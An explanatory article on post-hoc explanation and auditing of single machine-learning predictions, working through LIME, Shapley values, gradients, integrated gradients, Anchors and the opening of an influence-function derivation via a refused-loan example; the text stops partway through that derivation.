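# Explaining and Auditing Individual Model Predictions: Local Explanations and Influence Functions

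## What is an explanation of a single prediction, and what is an audit?

Post-hoc explanation methods explain what a trained machine learning model does. Those that explain a single prediction fall into two main families. Feature attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, attribute the prediction to parts of the input. Data attribution methods, of which influence functions are the best known, attribute it to training examples. Banks, hospitals and employers use models whose calculations nobody can follow by reading them, and people who must approve, contest or rely on a particular output use these methods to find out what it was based on. An audit is a systematic evaluation of a system or its outputs against criteria set in advance. An auditor can use explanations as evidence and can also audit the explanations themselves.

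### One refused loan

Suppose a person applies to a bank for a loan, and the application lists their income, debts, length of credit history and missed payments. The bank's model uses these to estimate the probability of default, say 0.30, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.20. In the United States, the bank must then send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing those reasons with a feature attribution method. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this proposal in detail.

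The applicant might want to know which inputs mattered to the model. Perhaps two missed payments account for most of the gap between their score of 0.30 and that of a typical approved applicant. We can give this answer by examining the trained model, without knowing how it was trained.

The applicant might instead ask which past borrowers' records affected the prediction. The model learned from records of earlier loans, and without a few of them it might have predicted 0.15 for this applicant. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask the counterfactual question of how the prediction would change if the model had been trained without a given example.

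The bank could have a full list of the inputs and past loans behind the 0.30 and still not know whether to trust it.

### Model, loss, gradient and Hessian

A model is a function f that takes an input x, here the application, and returns an output f(x, θ). The parameters θ are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, from a handful in a simple scorecard to billions in a large neural network. A training example z = (x, y) pairs an input with its known outcome y, here repayment or default.

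The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one example z. Under the common logarithmic loss, the loss for a borrower who defaulted is 0.11 if the model predicted a 0.9 probability of default, and 2.30 if it predicted 0.1. Training aims to find the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over all n training examples, (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), often with a penalty on extreme parameter values.

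The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on z would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of the parameters. If the loss curves sharply in some direction, even a small move that way raises it a lot, so the training data determine the parameters precisely in that direction. Quite different parameters can fit the data about equally well if they differ along a direction where the loss is nearly flat. A model with a million parameters has a gradient with a million entries and a Hessian with a trillion, so computing with the Hessian directly is infeasible for most neural networks.

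One can also take a gradient with respect to the input x, holding θ̂ fixed. Feature attribution is the study of how changing x affects a prediction when θ̂ is fixed, while data attribution is the study of how different training data would have changed θ̂.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is post-hoc if someone computes it for a finished model without changing the model. It is local if it concerns one prediction rather than the model's overall behaviour. For example, income may be the most important factor across all the bank's applicants but hardly affect the prediction for this one.

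Feature attribution assigns a score φᵢ(x) to each input feature i, and data attribution assigns a score ψⱼ(x) to each training example j. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation for both and adds a third kind, component attribution, which scores internal parts of the model such as neurons. For the refused loan, feature attribution gives four scores, and data attribution gives 50,000 if the bank trained its model on 50,000 past loans.

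Both kinds of score depend on a comparison. A feature attribution compares the input with a baseline, which might be a typical approved applicant. If that applicant scores 0.10, many methods divide the difference of 0.20 among the four features, and a different baseline would change that amount. The baseline is one of several choices behind a feature attribution, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions. For data attribution, the natural comparison is with a retrained model. The leave-one-out effect of a past loan is the change in the applicant's score when the bank deletes that loan from the training data and retrains the model.

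Attribution scores are easy to misread as causes. A high attribution for missed payments does not mean that missed payments lead to default. Nor does it mean that the applicant's score would have been lower had they paid on time, since that might have changed other entries in the application, such as the outstanding debt. Sarpong and Commey regard this confusion as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

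Many local explanations are simple stand-ins for the model f near one input x. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around x together with a simple classifier meant to agree with f inside that region. (Explanations based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, do not fit this definition.) Local fidelity is how closely the classifier matches f in the region. High local fidelity can be worthless. If the region contains only the applicant, the match is perfect, but the explanation contains nothing beyond the decision itself.

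### Faithful, stable, reliable

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, or how the model responds to a stated change. Plausibility is a separate property: how convincing people find the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against conflating the two, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when it has legal consequences. An applicant who receives a plausible but wrong reason has no cause to ask further.

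The result of applying that definition depends on which change is stated. Suppose the model refuses anyone with either a recent missed payment or very high debt, and the applicant has both. The bank's notice cites only the missed payment. If an auditor keeps that entry and blanks out the rest, the model still refuses, so the explanation gets the best possible score for sufficiency. If the auditor blanks out only the missed payment, the model still refuses because of the debt. The explanation therefore gets no credit for comprehensiveness, which rewards naming the features the decision depends on. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank a pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. In their view, faithfulness does not specify exactly what an explanation claims, and the explanation's use has to determine that. A notice that omits the debt is a poor one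 for an applicant who wants to know what to fix, even if it scores perfectly on sufficiency.

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a trivial edit to the input. A prediction is reliable if there are good grounds to expect it to be right. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, use two older criteria for reliability. Under the density criterion, a prediction is more reliable if the training data contain similar inputs. Under the local fit criterion, it is more reliable if the model has small errors on similar training examples. An explanation can also be reliable, meaning faithful and stable, even if the prediction it explains is not.

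An explanation can be accurate even when the prediction it explains is wrong. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier on images of handwritten digits and picked a test image it misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, they predicted how the loss on the test image would change without that training image, then removed it and retrained. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, so their estimates accurately described how the training data affected the error. In the loan example, the missed payments might belong to a stranger whose record the credit bureau mixed up with the applicant's. A feature attribution that ranks those payments highest would still be right about the model, and it would show the applicant what to dispute.

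Stability without faithfulness is even easier to produce. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how far an explanation Φ can move when the input x moves by at most a small distance r:

max ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The best possible sensitivity is zero, and any explanation that never changes achieves it. A bank that told every refused applicant "short credit history" would score zero. Yeh and colleagues call this optimum vacuous, so they lower sensitivity only while checking that fidelity does not fall.

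### Why average accuracy does not settle one case

The bank might defend the refusal by citing its test results. Suppose the model was right about 95% of 1,000 held-out applicants, whose records the bank kept out of training. The model made 50 errors, and its accuracy is 95% whether those errors are scattered at random or fall on the only 50 self-employed people in the sample. Schulam and Saria add that low average error gives no assurance once the population differs from the one that supplied the data.

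In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for the fall in their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients on average but for none of those under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients. A guarantee for each individual patient would rule this out, but earlier work had proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give one for continuous inputs unless its ranges have infinite expected length. Barber and colleagues show that settling for a guarantee over subgroups hardly helps. Guaranteeing 95% within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population requires ranges essentially as wide as those that are right 99.5% of the time on average. Any useful judgment about a single prediction therefore rests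 on some assumption, typically that similar cases have similar outcomes.

A bank finds out whether the applicants it accepts repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. Its test data therefore come from people it judged to be good risks, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing on them overestimates how well the model performs. The test is least informative about refused applicants. Accuracy also differs between groups. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that the standard deviation of the noise in US credit scores is about twice as large for minority consumers as for others, and traces this mainly to the underlying credit reports, so a better scoring algorithm may not fix it.

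Even with a perfectly representative test, several models would perform about equally well. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports that, on one real-world problem, a competing model with error within 1% of the original's gave 17% of individuals the opposite prediction. In data on violent reoffending, models within that same margin disagreed about 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians. Many of those people would have received a different prediction if the developer had chosen another of these models.

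Disagreement between equally valid models is a reason to doubt a prediction, but it doesn't prove the prediction wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which deals with medical diagnosis, distinguishes whether a prediction is correct from whether an equally valid model would have given a different one. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because several models can make the same mistake.

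### Three things to audit

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by their ties to the organisation under audit. Internal auditors are its employees, external auditors are its contractors, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, are neither. The target of an audit affects what the audit can establish as much as the auditor's ties do.

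Auditing a prediction means deciding whether to act on one output or pass the case to a person. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) distinguishes two ways such an audit can fail. It can let a wrong prediction through (audit risk) or send a correct one to a human expert unnecessarily (audit cost). Sending every case to the expert would reduce audit risk to zero, but the model would then serve no purpose.

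Auditing a model means testing its behaviour across many cases. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for bias before their first use and every year after that. A tool can pass and still have rejected one candidate for an absurd reason, just as a model with high average accuracy can be wrong about a single case.

Auditing an explanation means checking the explanation given for a decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a company that screens job applications and controls both the model and the software that explains it. The company could skew its explanations to look fair, so an auditor checks whether they agree with the model's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider passing this audit necessary but not sufficient for trust, since explanations can closely match the model and still mislead in other ways.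 Passing also does not show that the decisions were right.

People can easily shift from explaining a prediction to auditing the model. Someone who uses feature attributions to look for discrimination is auditing the model, and their finding can be no more reliable than the attributions.

### What the auditor can get at

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, supply the usual vocabulary for levels of access.

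| Access | What the auditor has | What it allows for a single prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choosing | Feature attributions that work by changing the input |
| Parameters (white-box) | Weights, internal activations and gradients | Feature attributions that use gradients |
| Training data and development records (outside-the-box) | Past examples, code, documentation | A search for similar or mislabelled examples; together with parameters, influence functions |

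Grey-box access is more than the ability to query a model but less than access to its parameters, for instance when a company reveals some internal activations. Access to the parameters does not necessarily include access to the training data. An auditor who has the bank's whole model but none of its past loans can study how the model treats this applicant, but cannot say which past borrowers were responsible. Some auditors have less than black-box access. In the setting that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse, the auditor gets decisions and explanations for a random sample of cases and cannot choose which ones.

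People disagree about how much access auditors should have. Companies want to protect trade secrets and personal data. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, partly because it exposes no proprietary code and the same test works on different systems. They accept that it will sometimes not be enough. Casper and colleagues object that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

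Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors with varying resources. More queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditors had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. But access to the model's internals was decisive when they had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or swapped in its response to a different input. The classifiers were small and the developers simulated, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a bank's system. Still, the contrast makes sense, because an auditor can estimate a group average from many queries but may have to look inside the model to check whether it produced a particular response.

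## How do LIME, SHAP and gradient methods explain a prediction by its inputs?

Sarpong and Commey classify the dozens of feature attribution methods by how they calculate each feature's score. Perturbation methods such as LIME alter the input and record how the output changes. Shapley methods such as SHAP divide the output among the features as partners would share a profit. Gradient methods use the slope of the output at the input, and path methods such as integrated gradients add up slopes between a baseline and the input. They treat Anchors, which returns a rule instead of scores, as a boundary case.

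### A score with an interaction

Suppose the bank's model is a small scorecard with two features. Let a be 1 if the applicant has recently missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if their debts are high and 0 otherwise. The risk score is

f(a, b) = 2a + 3b + 4ab

The applicant has a missed payment and high debt, so their input is (1, 1) and their score is 9. The baseline is an applicant with neither, who scores 0. A missed payment alone scores 2, and high debt alone scores 3. The other 4 points are added only when both occur, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide them between the two inputs. The methods differ mainly in how they handle those 4 points.

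### LIME: a straight line fitted nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. In five steps, it builds a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model near one input:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. The model itself may use quite different features.
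2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. For a text this means deleting words, and for an image it means greying out patches.
3. Query the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

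In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g, within a class G of simple models, that achieves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

This L measures how badly the surrogate matches the model, not how badly the model fits its training data:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered copy, and z′ records with ones and zeros which parts are still present in it. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K features. Finding the best K exactly is intractable, so they select features with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients by least squares.

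The scorecard has only four possible inputs, so we can use each once and skip the random sampling. With equal weights, the best-fitting linear function is g = −1 + 4a + 5b, so LIME gives 4 to the missed payment and 5 to the debt. This function predicts 8 for the applicant, but the model gives 9.

If each changed feature halves a copy's weight, as the formula for πₓ does with ordinary straight-line distance and σ of about 1.2, the applicant's own input has weight 1, the two inputs with one change have weight 1/2, and the baseline has weight 1/4. The best line becomes g = −1.78 + 4.67a + 5.67b. It predicts 8.56 for the applicant, which is closer to 9 because the applicant's own input now has the most weight in the fit. If each change multiplies the weight by r instead, the missed payment's score is 2 + 4/(1 + r). As the neighbourhood narrows, that score moves from 4 towards 6 and the score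 for debt moves from 5 towards 7, so both scores depend on r, which neither the model nor the applicant determines.

The explanation also depends on K, the limit on the number of features. With K = 1, LIME would keep only the debt and omit the missed payment, even though removing the missed payment would cut the applicant's score from 9 to 3.

Surrogates of this kind cannot represent some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent patches can express that, since the tone belongs to the whole image. A linear surrogate will also fit badly if the model curves sharply near the input. Whoever computes a LIME explanation can check its fit by measuring local fidelity on the altered copies, and can report that figure with the explanation.

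### Shapley values: an average over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Applied to a prediction, his method starts from the baseline, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the output, averaged over all possible orders of adding them.

If the missed payment is added first, it contributes 2 points, and the debt then contributes 7. If the debt is added first, it contributes 3, and the missed payment then contributes 6. The missed payment averages 4 points and the debt averages 5, so each feature gets half of the 4 points that appear only when both are present.

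For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features already present, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

What made this formula attractive is a proof that no other rule has all four of these properties:

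- **Completeness:** the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output. Game theorists call this efficiency.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get equal credit.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

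The scorecard shows why these four properties allow only one attribution. By linearity, we can attribute 2a, 3b and 4ab separately and add the results. The debt is a dummy in 2a, so by completeness the missed payment gets all 2 points. Likewise, the debt gets all of 3b. The two features are interchangeable in 4ab, so by symmetry and completeness each gets 2 points. The missed payment must therefore get 4 points in total and the debt 5. Linearity also lets us explain a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees by explaining each tree and averaging the explanations.

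Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined these ideas as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They observed that LIME and several other methods all produce explanations of the form φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ′, where zᵢ′ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not. They argued that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have three properties: the explanation matches the model's output exactly at the input (local accuracy), missing features get zero attribution (missingness), and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination (consistency). LIME's surrogate lacks local accuracy because it predicts 8.56 for a score of 9.

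Lundberg and Lee also claimed that symmetry was redundant given the other properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) refutes this with a counterexample that uses one fixed order of arrival for every input instead of averaging over orders. If the missed payment always arrives first, the scorecard's attributions are 2 and 7. This rule is complete and consistent, but it gives all 4 shared points to whichever feature comes last. Requiring symmetry rules out such fixed orders, so the uniqueness result for Shapley values still holds with that requirement added.

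### KernelSHAP: Shapley values by regression

Computing the formula directly takes 2ᵈ sets of features, which is 16 for four features and over a billion for thirty. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the values with LIME's own procedure, a weighted linear fit. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces the proximity weights with

π(z′) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where k is the number of features present and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present. In practice this means that the line must pass exactly through the baseline output and the explained output. For the scorecard, φ₀ must be 0 and the two attributions must sum to 9. Fitting the other two inputs, with scores of 2 and 3, as closely as possible under that constraint gives 4 and 5 again.

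With four features, SHAP's weights are 1/4 for copies that keep one feature, 1/8 for those that keep two, and 1/4 for those that keep three. A copy that keeps only one feature therefore counts as much as one that loses only one, whereas LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the input. So although a Shapley value explains a single prediction, it depends heavily on the model's outputs for inputs very unlike the one being explained.

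LIME with equal weights found the same coefficients as KernelSHAP only because the scorecard has no interaction among three or more features. For a model that outputs the product abc, at the input (1, 1, 1), each feature's coefficient is 1/4 with equal weights, but its Shapley value is 1/3.

### What replaces an absent feature?

Most models cannot run with an entry missing, so an "absent" entry has to be replaced by some value. The simplest option is to take that value from a single baseline input. If the baseline were an applicant with a missed payment but low debt, (1, 0), the gap to explain would be 9 − 2 = 7. The debt would get all 7 points and the missed payment none, because the applicant and the baseline differ only in debt.

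Sundararajan and Najmi use this to focus the explanation on things the applicant can change, which are usually what the applicant wants to hear about. They suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything else. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets zero even if the model penalizes it heavily, so an auditor looking for age discrimination would need a different baseline.

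Often no single baseline stands out, and the person explaining uses a whole population, such as the bank's past borrowers. There are then two ways to fill in the absent features. The marginal choice draws them from the population at large, ignoring the features that are present. The conditional choice draws them only from people who share the applicant's values on the features that are present. Suppose that half of past borrowers had both problems and half had neither, so the average score was 4.5:

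| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, no features fixed | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Missed payment fixed at 1 | 5.5 | 9 |
| High debt fixed at 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Both fixed at 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Shapley value of missed payment | 2 | 2.25 |
| Shapley value of high debt | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The conditional values are equal because, in this population, anyone with one problem also has the other. The model gives more points for debt, but this doesn't affect the conditional values. The marginal values do reflect it, but they depend on the model's scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1), combinations that no past borrower had.

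Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then approximated these with marginal averages, which assumes the features are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should instead be defined with marginal averages. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world, and that anyone can change one input while leaving the rest alone. In their example, the model f = x₁ doesn't use a second feature, x₂, which always equals x₁ in the data. Both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), conditional averages give each feature 1/4, while marginal averages give 1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

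Sundararajan and Najmi warn that this could mislead fairness audits, because someone could wrongly conclude that a model uses a protected feature. They also point out that conditional averages are hard to estimate. If no past borrower shares any of the applicant's exact values, the most obvious estimate gives every feature the same credit, whatever the model does. One can instead match borrowers with similar values, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be.

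In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend both marginal and conditional attributions, for different purposes. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under conditional attribution because it correlates with the inputs. They think this could help show that a model depends on a sensitive feature indirectly, through correlated features. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than marginal ones did, because the model had used only some genes from each correlated group.

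For loans, Chen and colleagues favour marginal Shapley values. They trained a default model on data from the lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the population average in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. As they partly acknowledge, this was nearly inevitable. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when you set that feature to the average. A better reason to use marginal values in a refusal notice is that the applicant is asking about the bank's model, and a feature the model ignores cannot have affected its decision.

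### The gradient and its blind spot

If the model is differentiable, the quickest attribution is its gradient with respect to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, credit the idea to Baehrens and colleagues (2010) and Simonyan and colleagues (2013). For the scorecard,

∂f/∂a = 2 + 4b = 6 and ∂f/∂b = 3 + 4a = 7

These sum to 13, although the applicant's score is 9. The gradient counts the 4 shared points once for each feature, since either feature could remove all of them by changing alone. It also depends on units because it is a rate of change. For example, measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its gradient by 1,000. Many people therefore multiply the gradient by the feature's value, which makes no difference for the input (1, 1).

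Gradients mislead more seriously where the output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. A risk score that reaches its maximum after one missed payment behaves the same way. The gradient is zero for an applicant with two missed payments, so missed payments appear not to matter, even though they account for the entire score.

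### Integrated gradients: slopes along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by measuring the slope all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x, and not only at the end. The integrated gradient of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. In the levelling-off example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope of 1/2 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. On the scorecard, both features equal α along the path. The slope for the missed payment is 2 + 4α, which averages 4, and the slope for the debt is 3 + 4α, which averages 5.

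Integrated gradients are complete for any differentiable function. At each small step along the path, the change in output is the sum over features of slope times distance moved. Adding these products over all the steps gives each feature's attribution, so the attributions sum to the total change in output.

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so completeness can be used to check the approximation. With m equal steps and the gradient measured at the far end of each, the scorecard's attributions are 4 + 2/m and 5 + 2/m. One step gives 6 and 7, the same as the plain gradient. Twenty steps give 4.1 and 5.1, which sum to 9.2 instead of 9. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps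 if it is off. This check tests whether the integral is accurate, but not whether the baseline was sensible.

Like Shapley values, integrated gradients satisfy linearity and give zero to any feature the model ignores. They also depend only on the function a network computes, not on how its layers are arranged. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backwards through the network using special rules and can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

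Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to treat symmetric features equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts this history and proves that each of four sets of axioms singles out integrated gradients within a defined class of methods. One set consists of completeness, linearity, the dummy property and a condition that combines symmetry with monotonicity.

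Shapley values and integrated gradients are each the unique method satisfying their own set of axioms, but the axioms differ, and the two methods sometimes give different attributions. They give the same attributions on the scorecard and on any other sum of products of distinct features. But suppose a bank scores applicants by the lower of two ratings, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight path from baseline to input, x₁ is always the lower rating, so integrated gradients give it the whole output of 1. Shapley values give each rating 1/2, because they average over both orders of switching the ratings to their input values, and in each order the score rises from 0 to 1 only at the second switch. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

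Sundararajan and Najmi relate Shapley values to integrated gradients by cutting every feature into many small increments and computing Shapley values with each increment as a separate player. As the increments shrink, the total for each feature approaches its integrated gradient. The ordinary Shapley calculation changes each feature in one jump, while integrated gradients change all features together in small steps. Both methods can require the model's output for unrealistic inputs. Shapley values for an image use pictures that mix pixels from the photograph and the baseline, and integrated gradients for the scorecard use the risk score of someone with half a missed payment.

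Choosing the baseline requires as much care as it does for Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with an output near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image for a network that recognizes objects. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, so with that baseline every black pixel gets zero attribution, even if the model recognizes a cat by its black fur.

### Anchors: a rule and the region where it holds

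LIME does not indicate how far from the input its coefficients still apply. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, addressed this with a second method in *Anchors* (2018). This method explains a prediction by a rule that is enough, with high probability, to produce that prediction, for example "missed payment and high debt, therefore refused."

A rule's precision is the probability that the model makes the same prediction for a randomly altered input that still satisfies the rule. Its coverage is the share of inputs the rule applies to. *MAnchors* (2025) formalizes the method as returning the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. An earlier version of the idea, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough. The search relies on sampling because checking every rule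 and computing precision exactly are both infeasible.

Anchors explains a decision, so the scorecard needs a cut-off. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores 5 or more, and the method samples all four combinations of inputs equally often. The rule "missed payment" has a precision of only 50%, because half of the people who satisfy it have low debt and get the loan. The rule "high debt" also has a precision of 50%. Only the two conditions together reach 100%, with a coverage of 25%. If the bank lowered the cut-off to 2.5, "high debt" would be enough alone, with a coverage of 50%. The missed payment would then drop out of the explanation, even though the applicant's score of 9 and all the attributions above would stay the same.

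The sampling distribution matters as much here as the neighbourhood does in LIME. With the cut-off of 5, if 96% of the sampled inputs had high debt, independently of missed payments, the rule "missed payment" would have 96% precision and pass a 95% threshold. It would be accurate for people like those in the sample but useless to an applicant with low debt.

### Which number should the applicant get?

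Which number is useful depends on what the applicant wants to know. The gradient, 6, is how far their score would fall if the missed payment disappeared from their record and nothing else changed. (In a model with curves, the gradient would only approximate this.) An applicant who used the Shapley value of 4 instead would expect a new score of 5 and another refusal, but the real new score is 3, and the bank would approve the loan. The Shapley values, 4 and 5, are a reasonable way to divide the gap between this applicant and one with neither problem, because they add up to the 9 points that fixing both problems removes, whereas the gradients, 6 and 7, add up to 13. LIME's 4.67 is the slope of the best line through a particular neighbourhood, so it is hard to use without knowing the neighbourhood's width.

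None of these numbers results from a bug or a bad approximation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same baseline, path, perturbations and definition of an absent feature. Otherwise, the disagreement may come entirely from these choices, which the person computing the explanation makes, often by accepting a software package's defaults. For example, a bank can choose the baseline (1, 0) and truthfully report that the missed payment contributed nothing. An attribution is therefore impossible to interpret without its baseline and settings, and Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting them.

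### Access and computation

The methods also differ in how much computation an auditor needs to run them. In Sarpong and Commey's comparison, this ranges from a single pass through the model to a number of queries that doubles with each added feature. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values by working through the branches. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, rather than exponentially with the number of features.

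| Method | Access needed | Computation for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Queries | Typically thousands of queries |
| KernelSHAP | Queries, plus a baseline input or population | One query per sampled set of features, multiplied by the number of baseline inputs |
| TreeSHAP | The trees themselves | A fast exact calculation |
| Gradient | Parameters of a differentiable model | One forward and one backward pass |
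| Integrated gradients | Parameters of a differentiable model, plus a baseline | Usually 20 to 300 such passes |
| Anchors | Queries, plus a distribution to sample from | Many queries, depending on how long the search takes |

KernelSHAP needs 100,000 queries to the model to explain one refusal if it uses 1,000 sets of features and a baseline population of 100 past borrowers. That many queries take little compute for a scorecard but a lot for a large network. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one from Google's Inception image network.

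An auditor without the parameters can estimate a gradient by changing each feature slightly and querying the model again. This fails if the bank discloses only its decisions, because a tiny change almost never changes the decision, so the estimated gradient is zero nearly everywhere. LIME, KernelSHAP and Anchors all work with decisions alone, but the scores carry less information. With the cut-off at 5, the scorecard refuses only applicants who have both problems, and the Shapley values of the refusal are 1/2 and 1/2, so the auditor can no longer tell that the model gives more weight to debt than to missed payments.

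## How do influence functions trace a prediction to its training data?

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. For example, mistyping the 10 in 1, 2, 3, 10 as 1,000 raises the mean from 4 to 251.5 but leaves the median at 2.5. In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel wrote about the "influence curve", which shows how much an estimate changes when an observation at a given value gets slightly more weight. Around 1980 Cook and Weisberg used the same idea to find the observations that most changed a regression model. According to Koh and Liang, this early work focused on exact answers for small datasets, and one example had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Their own paper adapted the calculation to machine learning models far too large for exact answers.

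### Deriving the formula

Measuring a leave-one-out effect requires fully retraining the model for every deleted example. Influence functions avoid this by estimating the effect of slightly changing one example's weight, then extrapolating linearly to deletion.

Let R(θ) be the average training loss, which θ̂ minimizes. Give one training example z an extra weight ε, and let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimize the new total, R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε to 0 gives the original model. Setting it to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to deleting it. The derivation has five steps:

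1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0 for every small ε.
2. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The first term changes only because the parameters move, and the Hessian H converts that movement into a change of gradient. The result is H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0.
3. Solve for the movement: dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
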